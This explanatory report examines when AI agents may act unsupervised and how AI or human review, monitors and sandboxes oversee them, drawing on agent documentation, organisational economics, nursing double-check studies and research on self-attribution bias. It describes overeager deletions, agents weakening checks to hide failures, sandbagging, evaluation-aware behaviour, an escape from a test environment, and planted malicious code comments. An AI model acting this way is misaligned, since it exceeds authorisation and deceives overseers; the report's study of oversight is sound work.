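# When an AI agent may act alone and when another AI or a person should review it

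## What does it mean to let an AI agent act alone, and what counts as independent review?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. Programming is the main use so far. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of traffic to the company's Claude models. Whoever uses an agent has to decide which actions it can take immediately and which must wait for a reviewer. A reviewer is a person or another AI that judges the action or the work and can stop it or send it back. In this report, the author is the agent whose action or work is under review.

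The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 proposals from people on Twitter before he chose, in September 2025, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's study uses much the same definition. Neither version specifies how much the agent may do unsupervised, which is a separate choice.

### Tool calls

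A tool call is a request that the model makes and other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits the name of a tool and a set of arguments, such as the command-line tool and the text of a command. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads it and either makes another request or finishes. Before running a request, the software can hold it until a reviewer has answered.

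Whoever runs the tool controls the gap between a call being requested and being run, though. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, and the customer's application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished. Adding a reviewer to the application therefore does not let the customer approve or block each of those calls before it runs.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

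An agent's capability is what it can do, its authority is what someone has permitted it to do, and its autonomy is the range of actions it may take without prior approval. An agent that is allowed to release new software only after an engineer signs off has authority without autonomy. An agent running with every check switched off has a lot of autonomy, but it can still do things nobody authorised.

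*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from capability. It describes five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and request, in which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints and a high-autonomy agent as one that decides and executes on its own. A weak agent can still have high autonomy, as in Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that has only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

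In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built this into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. They grade an agent's capability on one five-step scale and the autonomy it is allowed on another. The capability grade limits the autonomy grade. How much autonomy the agent gets within that limit depends on how much damage it could do, whether the damage could be undone, and who would answer for it. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but must still ask first.

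There is some evidence that an agent's autonomy in practice does not depend only on its capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest periods (the top 0.1%) that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, whereas capability alone would have produced jumps. Anthropic concludes that users give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. Anthropic sells the product, and it acknowledges that the length of these periods is a rough measure of autonomy.

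Limits on an agent's authority also need to be enforced. An instruction in a prompt influences an agent's behaviour but does not prevent it from acting otherwise. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to financial research that may still be able to write a valid order to a broker. Blocking that order requires a permission system outside the model, because the agent's assigned role does not stop it.

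### Four arrangements, and one example

Git is a program that tracks versions of code. A branch in Git is a named line of work, such as a half-finished feature. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share others through a server. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, which is adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour.

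Anthropic calls this deletion irreversible, which is a little too strong. According to the *Remote Branches* chapter of Git's manual, the command only removes a pointer, and the server generally keeps the data until it next purges data that nothing points to. The work is often easy to recover if somebody notices in time, but the person who loses it may be a colleague who didn't know about the clean-up.

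The agent can act alone within fixed limits, usually set by a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it from reaching anything outside. In a sandbox with no network access, the agent can delete local branches, but a command to delete branches on the server fails. Nobody has to judge each action, so the limit is predictable and takes little effort to apply. However, it also blocks the deletion when the user has specifically asked for it. And if the limits allow access to the server, the agent can delete the branches there before anyone reviews the action.

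In self-review, an agent judges its own output within the conversation that produced it, so the decision stays with the agent. It rereads the request, its list of branches and its reasons for thinking them old. If it assumed at the start that "branches" included those on the server, that assumption is still in the conversation. Self-review is probably most useful when it ends in a question to the user. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude categorized the stops, and Anthropic warns that the model may not be stopping at the right moments.

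In review by a second AI, another model receives the user's words and the agent's proposed command, and decides only whether the command should run. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for such a reviewer in the company's coding agent Codex, describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The second AI replaces the person who would approve actions outside the sandbox, but the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the reviewer works as intended, it refuses a mass deletion of branches on a shared server when the user's request was vague. The agent then deletes only the local branches or asks the user.

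When a person must approve a command, the agent shows it to them and waits. The person may know things that no transcript contains, for example that a colleague on leave still needs one of the branches, or what "old" was supposed to mean. The agent has to wait for an answer, and the check is only as good as the attention the person gives it. Watching the agent run, ready to interrupt, is different from approving the command first, because a deletion takes only a second or two and the interruption may well come after it.

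### What makes a review independent

A review is independent when the reviewer did not produce the work, does not share the author's conversation and does not depend on the author's account of the work. Self-review meets none of these conditions, and human approval can fail the last one. A person who reads an agent's summary, "removing 14 stale branches", and approves without looking at the branch names has relied entirely on the agent's account.

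AI reviewers also differ in how much they rely on what the agent has written. Anthropic gives its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls, so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. OpenAI's reviewer relies more on the agent's writing but has more information, because it also sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, though not its hidden reasoning, and can make read-only checks of its own.

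The definition does not specify which model does the reviewing. Fresh-context review uses the same model as the author, but in a new conversation that does not include the author's conversation. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer. The concern with fresh-context review is correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models (or two copies of one model) tend to make on the same cases, so that one fails to catch the other's. Only measurement can show how large this effect is.

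### Was it authorised, and is it correct?

Authorisation review checks whether an action falls within what the user permitted. For the branches, that depends on how the user worded the request. Anthropic has its reviewer read requests narrowly and treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches therefore does not cover a batch deletion, and the reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

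Correctness review checks whether finished work does what the user asked. The user's message doesn't show whether these branches are really old or whether the team has already merged their contents into the main code, so the reviewer has to look in the repository or run something.

An action can pass the check on authority and fail the check on correctness, or the reverse. If a user writes "delete the merged branches on the server" and the agent deletes six of the nine and reports the job done, it has stayed within its authority but done the work wrong. In another case, every branch the agent deletes is dead and the command runs perfectly, but the user meant the branches on the laptop. That is an overeager action, a step taken in good faith towards the user's goal that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic distinguishes it from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what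 the action will affect, for example by mistaking a colleague's branch for its own. The two can overlap, because an agent with permission to delete merged branches that also deletes an unmerged one has both made an error and exceeded its permission.

OpenAI has built separate reviewers for an agent's actions and for its code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that judges requests to leave the sandbox. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one that reads finished code for bugs. The code reviewer is the same underlying model that wrote the code, given a different task. Good results from one of these reviewers are not evidence about the other.

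### When the review happens

Review before the act is the only kind that prevents the deletion. It also makes the agent wait, every time.

A reviewer can also check the agent's work later, before others build on it. Suppose that instead of deleting old branches itself, the agent writes a script to delete them every night. It submits the script as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. The reviewer can spend an hour on the script, run it on a copy and send it back while no branch is at risk. Correctness review mostly happens at this stage, because there is finished work to test.

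A reviewer can also work afterwards, from the record. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and passes suspicious cases to people, according to the company's own account, as reported by the trade news site IT Brief Australia. Half an hour is probably soon enough to restore the pointers for the branches, but it may be too late for a password that an agent has posted on a public website. Whether late review is good enough depends largely on reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists it among the properties that should shape how a task is handed over.

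### A second agent that reviews and a second agent that helps

A multi-agent system is several agents that share a task and pass work or messages to one another. People also use the term for an author with a reviewer, which can cause confusion. In the branch example, an orchestrator (an agent that splits up a task and hands out the parts) might give the local branches to one sub-agent and the server's branches to another. Both sub-agents are assigned to do the cleanup, not to refuse any of it.

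Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the acting agent because an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Organisations have long had a similar rule, called separation of duties, which prevents any single party from both carrying out and approving a sensitive action.

Adding sub-agents can make authorisation harder to judge. Under Tomašev and colleagues' definition, delegation passes on authority and responsibility along with part of a task. When an orchestrator writes "delete these 14 branches on the server", the sub-agent receives this as its user's instruction. To a reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's conversation, the deletion looks fully authorised, although the human user never mentioned the server. Anthropic therefore also checks the handover, where a reviewer can still see that the order was an agent's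 choice.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer stops 8 of those along with 20 harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. For correctness review, the rows become wrong and correct results, and the arithmetic is the same. Technical papers usually call the catch rate "recall" or report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is 20% here.

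The catch rate and the false alarm rate mean little separately, since a reviewer that stops everything has a catch rate of 100%. Even together they can mislead. Although the false alarm rate was only 2%, just 8 of the 28 stopped actions, or 29%, were harmful. This share, called the reviewer's "precision", falls as harm gets rarer. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and both rates stay the same, about 1 in 26 stopped actions is harmful, and whoever handles the stops spends nearly all of that time on harmless ones. People tend to switch off a check like that. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in their code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms.

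## What do organisations do when they delegate authority?

Companies, charities and hospitals had to decide who may act alone long before AI agents existed. Most let people act within limits and require someone else's approval for larger or riskier decisions. Economists have explained why organisations do this and why the approval often means little, and medical researchers have measured how many mistakes a second person catches.

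### Four steps in a decision

In many organisations, the people who make the decisions bear little of the financial result. The managers of a large company spend the shareholders' money, and the director of a charity spends the donors'. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) try to explain how such organisations survive. Their paper divides a decision into four steps: initiation (producing a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well people did and rewarding them accordingly). It groups initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

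In the branch example, the agent initiates the deletion by preparing a command and implements it by running the command. A reviewer who must approve the command before it runs ratifies the deletion. OpenAI's monitor reads coding sessions after they end, so it can monitor actions but not ratify them.

Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate the management of decisions from their control wherever the people who manage them do not bear a major share of the gains and losses. Without this separation, those people could favour themselves at the expense of owners or donors. The separation doesn't require a special class of approvers, because a manager can propose her own projects and approve those of her staff, as long as she does not have sole say over both proposing and approving the same project.

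In a small firm, one person often does everything. The owner of a workshop has what Fama and Jensen call specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, so an outside approver would need a long explanation before every purchase. The owner also loses her own money if she decides badly, which protects the business without an approver. But because most of her wealth is in one business, she may turn down risks worth taking.

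Law and accounting partnerships combine the two approaches. The team that handles a client knows the client best and makes most decisions about the case without separate approval. Partners share liability for one another's work, so they have a reason to monitor it. A committee decides whether to open an office or admit a new partner.

In nonprofits, the size of the organisation and the spread of knowledge don't explain why someone separate approves decisions. In a small performing company, the artistic director usually chooses the performers and initiates and carries out the major decisions. Nobody else knows as much, so a separate approver seems wasteful, yet these companies have boards. Fama and Jensen explain this by the fact that the director is spending donors' money and no owner stands to lose by it. The one exception they know of among nonprofits that live on donations is the Roman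 Catholic Church, whose parish councils only advise. They argue that a priest's vows, and training that is of little use outside the Church, partly take the place of a board by tying his interests to the Church's.

Fama and Jensen support this by pointing out that very different kinds of surviving organisations share the same structure. They did not compare similar organisations with and without separate approval, so we can't tell from their evidence how much separate approval helps. Their rule implies that an AI agent should not ratify its own important decisions, even when it knows the task better than anyone else, because it bears none of the loss when it decides badly. The difficulty is that someone who knows the task less well must then ratify them.

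### Why a poorly informed approver approves everything

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They use a simple model to show how someone can have formal authority but very little real authority.

A principal and her subordinate face several projects that look alike at the start. At least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. By putting in effort, the subordinate finds out what the projects are worth with probability e, and the principal does so with probability E. Her best project is worth B to her. The subordinate may prefer another one, perhaps because it is less work or better for his career. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests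 agree. If the principal keeps the right to decide, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

minus the cost of her own effort. When she is informed, she picks her best project. When only the subordinate is informed, she accepts whatever he proposes, since it is worth something on average and she has no better way to choose.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time and the principal 10% of the time. The principal picks the project herself in 10% of cases, which adds 10 to her expected result. In another 72%, she approves a proposal she can't judge, which adds about 43. In the remaining 18%, neither of them is informed and no project goes ahead. If she refused every proposal she couldn't judge, she would expect only 10. Given how little she knows, her best policy is therefore to approve them all.

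The principal could check more, but the benefit may not justify the effort. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With the numbers above, one extra percentage point of E is worth 0.52. If the subordinate's interests were almost identical to hers, with an α of 0.95, it would be worth only 0.24. A principal with a reliable and well-meaning subordinate therefore has good reason to stop checking, and so, probably, does a person who approves the actions of an AI agent that is nearly always right. If they do stop, they approve the few bad proposals along with the good ones.

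The principal is also more likely to approve without looking when she is overloaded or in a hurry. Each additional subordinate makes it harder for her to attend to the others. In a version of the model where a product becomes obsolete after a fixed time, she investigates less when that time is shorter, and not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole give the example of the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it arrives. A person who gets dozens of approval requests a day from a coding agent that sits idle until each is answered is both overloaded and in a hurry.

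Adding approvers does not necessarily help. If several co-owners share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and can hope that another will. Under ordinary assumptions about how burdensome effort is, the group then knows less than a single owner would. More approvers do help when each can easily do a little checking but would find it very hard to do more.

In this model, checking also discourages the subordinate, who puts less effort into finding good projects the more often the principal overrules him. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking simply improves behaviour. Authorisation review is closer to the embezzlement case, at least when the user's permission is clear. Correctness review is closer to the choice among projects, since the reviewer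 often doesn't know beforehand what a good result looks like.

In the model, an uninformed principal still has one useful power when a project would do her real harm and the subordinate can give her evidence she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful project. She still won't know whether it is the best one, but she won't have to take its safety on trust. In the branch example, a reviewer who knows nothing about the code could insist on a list showing that the main code already contains every commit on the branches marked for deletion.

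Aghion and Tirole also consider letting the subordinate start a project without approval and letting the principal stop it later. If stopping it costs 30 and the better alternative is worth either 10 or 100, the principal stops the project only when the alternative is worth 100. This saves her attention for the cases that matter, but it works only if the damage can be reversed at a reasonable cost.

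The paper is theoretical, with illustrations, and acknowledges that real authority is hard to measure. It notes that counting how often a boss overrules her staff can mislead, because people don't propose what they expect her to reject. The same caution applies to an AI reviewer that rarely stops anything. The agent may be behaving well, the reviewer may be missing things, or the agent may have learned which requests get through.

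### Spending limits, separate duties and four eyes

Organisations turn these ideas into fairly simple rules. A company might let a team leader spend up to £1,000 and a department head up to £20,000, with anything larger going to the finance director. Such limits reserve the finance director's attention, which is the scarcest, for the largest sums. This is similar to Aghion and Tirole's model, which recommends delegating decisions that matter little to the principal. However, somebody can get around a spending limit by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. The kind of decision also matters. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies often leave purchasing and manufacturing to the managers of their divisions, but traditionally keep advertising and bargaining with unions at headquarters, because a mistake there harms the rest of the firm.

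Auditing textbooks recommend separation of duties. In the example that Fama and Jensen cite, whoever bills customers should not also receive or record their payments. A clerk who did both could pocket a payment and adjust the bill to hide it. Separation of duties is also a rule in computer security, listed as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. An organisation that follows AC-5 identifies which duties need separating and sets people's access to its systems to match. For example, the person who grants access rights should not also run the audit logs.

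The four-eyes rule, common in banking, requires two people to approve a transaction before it goes through. People often mention it together with separation of duties, but the two work differently. Separation of duties keeps a billing clerk from stealing payments by ensuring they never pass through her hands, so it works even if her colleagues are inattentive. The four-eyes rule is only useful if the second person looks at the payment before signing.

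### How well do second checks work in hospitals?

Hospitals have a four-eyes rule for many medicines, which requires a second nurse to check the drug before the first nurse gives it. Researchers have tested this rule more thoroughly than most similar rules. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the patient's chart without knowing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second part of the answer, for example by saying "this is 5 ml of paracetamol" and then asking for confirmation. This makes the second nurse more likely to repeat the first nurse's mistake.

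In 2016, observers on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses carried one out for only 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, and the check was incomplete or missing for the remaining 6.5%. The policy described the independent procedure in detail, with a flow chart, so vague instructions don't explain the result.

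The required checks made no visible difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These errors include departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy as well as from the prescription. Adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances did not reveal an effect either. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which adds up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

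The results were better where policy left the choice to the nurses. They asked for a second check on about a quarter of those doses. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. It seems plausible that a check does more good when someone asks for it because they are unsure, but the checks were not randomly assigned, and the checked doses may have differed from the rest in ways the adjustment missed.

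The Sydney data included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps when nurses achieve it. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested this by putting 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. Pairs who checked independently caught 78% of the errors, and nurses working alone caught 66%. All of the benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 83% in independent pairs and 63% alone. Early-career nurses did no better in pairs, and they caught fewer errors as the first checker of a pair than when working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for co-owners who leave the investigating to each other.

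Older evidence on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study in the review measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. An early comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference of one error for roughly every 1,200 doses. At Sydney's 6.4 minutes a check, double-checking that many doses would take more than 120 hours of nurses'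 time.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error. In the other 15, the check apparently did not cover that step. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. It also warns that a signature in the record does not prove that the check was independent.

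The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, objected to the conclusions of Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It argued that providers should still use these checks, but judiciously. The later trial gives this position some support, since independent checks by experienced nurses caught more errors. It does not support the Sydney hospital's practice of requiring a second check for nearly everything.

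### Applying these ideas to AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, draw on research on human organisations to design delegation to AI agents and between them. They start from the conflict of interest between a principal and a subordinate. They say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that an agent can still pursue the wrong goal because its developers specified its objective badly or because it found a loophole. They also report that some models in controlled experiments have deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. So α can be low even when an agent has nothing like a career interest.

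The idea of an authority gradient comes from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between crew members can keep the junior one from speaking up. AI agents may have the same problem because training tends to make models agreeable and inclined to follow instructions. An agent may therefore carry out a bad order from an orchestrator without objecting.

A related concept is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate follows without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that for current AI systems, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. In a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding at the top can then pass all the way down unquestioned. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context and either challenge it or ask a person. In the branch example, the sub-agent would ask whether the user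 meant the server.

In their view, the right level of oversight depends on more than reversibility. Tasks with results that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, require less trust in whoever does them. They also suggest that for some high-stakes work, a human could be cheaper than an AI agent once the cost of monitoring the agent is included. This is a proposed framework, and the evidence for its organisational parts concerns people rather than AI agents.

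*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole to propose a more mathematical method. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated, and adjusts the weight on the AI's recommendation as it gathers evidence about the AI's reliability. If the AI recommends putting 20% of a fund into an asset, the validated process recommends 10%, and the AI's weight is 0.3, the fund invests 13%. The weight depends mainly on outside validation and hardly at all on how confident the AI claims to be. In Dixon's simulations this method did best overall, although a simpler rule that stayed close to the validated process beat it when the AI was persistently poor. The method suits decisions about quantities, but approving an agent's action, such as deleting a branch, is usually a yes-or-no decision.

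### An agent has no job to lose

Organisations that delegate authority to people rely on the threat of punishment as well as on approvals. An employee who abuses her authority may lose her job, her professional licence or her freedom, and she knows this when she decides. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that nothing equivalent affects an AI agent. After an incident, engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the agent had no career at stake when it chose the action, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

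DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his main example comes from scientific computing. An agent has to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could loosen the tolerance the simulation has to meet, or drop the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either change might get the run to finish while hiding a real problem with the physics. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that it could harm her later. The agent may well predict that the change will hide the problem, but it won't suffer the consequences.

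He applies the argument to the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over several days. In his reading, the system pursued its assigned objective throughout, even after containment failed. He concludes that a better-behaved model would not have removed the need to control the conditions in which the agent acted.

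One objection is that society already handles machines without threatening them. Nobody tries to deter an autopilot, and the law holds manufacturers and operators responsible instead. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, but he points out that liability affects what an agent does only through what the organisation does beforehand. A company that fears a lawsuit has to set up permissions, approvals and logs, or the liability arrives only after the damage. Another objection is that future systems might come to care about their own reputation or survival, so penalties would work on them. He replies that such a system would also have a reason to hide its defects and resist being shut down.

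The hospital evidence suggests that this asymmetry matters more for some failures than for others. Nurses have careers and licences to protect, yet they let through all 29 errors in the simulated resuscitations. Fear of dismissal discourages people from knowingly breaking rules and perhaps from being careless, but it does little about a mistake that nobody has noticed. The missing deterrent is therefore mainly a problem for authorisation, where the agent has a tempting shortcut that it shouldn't take. Correctness depends on somebody finding the error, whether a person or an agent made it.

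Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors take their role seriously because their reputations, and so their other positions, depend on it. An AI reviewer has no job or reputation to lose, so an organisation can't rely on incentives to keep it careful and has to measure the share of errors it catches instead. This is much easier to measure for an AI than for a person. A company can test an AI reviewer on thousands of cases with planted errors, whereas the 2026 nursing trial needed 41 two-hour simulations.

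### Shared faults, cheap review and hard limits

The four-eyes rule assumes that the second person might notice what the first one missed. Two nurses trained in different years at different schools have different blind spots, but two copies of one model may share theirs. Starting the review in a fresh conversation keeps the second copy from being primed by the first copy's reasoning, but it does not remove their tendency to make the same mistakes.

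Software, however, can enforce the independence that the Sydney hospital failed to get from its written policy. Nothing stops two nurses at a bedside from talking, but the program that calls an AI reviewer can withhold the author's explanation every time.

AI review is also cheap and fast, which removes much of the overload and urgency in Aghion and Tirole's model. A reviewer that takes seconds can look at every action that needs approval. But the reviewer may still lack information it needs. If nothing in the files or the conversation mentions that a colleague still needs a branch, the reviewer won't know, and its approval will be as uninformed as the overworked boss's. If the AI reviewer passes difficult cases to a person, that person can still become overloaded.

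Another drawback in their model is that a subordinate stops trying when his boss keeps overruling him. This may not apply to AI agents, since there is no obvious reason why an agent would put in less effort for fear of a veto. It would still be worth measuring whether a model works less carefully when it is told in its instructions that a reviewer will check the result, as the less experienced nurses seem to have done.

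The largest practical difference between employees and AI agents is probably how firmly an organisation can limit what they do. Much of an employee's authority rests on trust, since a person with a key to the building can open many doors she has no business opening. An agent can be given a key that opens only one door and expires in an hour. It can also work on a copy of the data, which makes Aghion and Tirole's option of acting first and stopping later much easier, because undoing the work may only mean deleting the copy. An agent can therefore have considerable freedom within such limits, even though it has no stake in the outcome.

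Spending limits carry over to AI agents, but they have to apply to everything that follows from the user's original request, not just to each agent separately. An employee who wants to get around a £1,000 limit has to split her purchases, and accounts may notice. An orchestrator can create fifty sub-agents in a few seconds, and each might spend £900 in good faith on its own part of the task. The total would be £45,000, although no agent had exceeded the £1,000 limit.

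## How different from the author must a reviewer be?

Whoever sets up an AI reviewer can choose how much it shares with the author. In self-review, it shares both the author's conversation and the author's model. In fresh-context review it shares only the model, and in cross-model review it shares neither. Each step takes some money or effort, so an organisation needs to know how many more errors the reviewer will catch.

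Most of the evidence is about reviewers checking whether work is correct. Much less of it covers how different a reviewer must be from an agent to notice that the agent has exceeded its authority.

### The same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how far to trust a model's judgment of its own work, such as a coding agent's rating of a change it has just made. They had models judge actions in three conversation layouts. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn layout, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn layout, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout implies that the model took it.

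The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Opus model, all released in 2025 or earlier. The main tests used four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

- The models fixed real bugs from open-source projects, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked.
- The models worked on code in which the researchers had planted comments that posed as notes from the maintainers and encouraged insecure changes. The researchers kept only the cases where the model had followed the bad advice.
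- The models judged actions in 200 written scenarios, such as phishing emails, fake technical-support messages and genuine system notices.
- The models played an email assistant that was under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

For the bug fixes, the researchers scored the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. The ratings therefore put a broken fix ahead of a working one in about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation, but in about 11 pairs in 100 when the model rated its work in the same reply.

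Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have corrected for it by requiring a higher score before accepting a fix, but changing the required score can't restore the lost ability to distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

The effect on insecure code was larger. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a change that followed the planted advice when the layout implied that the model had written it. In the email simulation, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 out of 10 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

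Telling a model who wrote the insecure code had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias therefore seems to come from the action's position in the conversation much more than from the model's knowledge of who wrote it. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered had no consistent effect either.

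Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When the reviewer judged another model's fixes, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the layout presented them as its own. A company that tested its self-reviewing agent this way would expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get about 0.9 in use. To detect the bias, it has to test the agent on work the agent has just produced.

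Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts were simple. They did not study long, multi-step sessions, which are the main way people use coding agents, so the size of the bias in those sessions is unknown. They also don't know what causes the bias. They offer only an analogy to commitment bias, people's tendency to defend a course of action because they started it.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a 2024 finding that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models do much of this checking unprompted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in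 only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that has already checked its work while writing it probably gains less from being asked to check it again.

### A new conversation with the same model

Starting a new conversation removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it is less clear that this helps the model find errors it would otherwise overlook.

Song tested this with 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. A model, probably Claude Opus 4.6, wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that the review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Fresh-context review scored 28.6% and self-review 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison is also a little unfair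 to fresh-context review, because only the self-reviewer could see the original request.

The two kinds of review also found much the same errors. Both found about 60% of the errors that either one found, which is similar to the overlap between two self-reviews (62%) or two fresh-context reviews (52%). A fresh context seems to help the model judge what it notices more fairly, but not to notice different things. Song also tested a second look in the same conversation. After a reviewer had given its findings, Song told it that it might have missed something and asked it to check again. This second pass had an F1 score of only 21.7%, significantly below that of fresh-context review.

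*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger benefit on programming tasks. The study used 116 medium and hard competition problems and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the latter running in OpenAI's Codex. One model wrote a program, then either the same model or the other one reviewed the draft against the problem and returned a final program. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged but could not run code. The final program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

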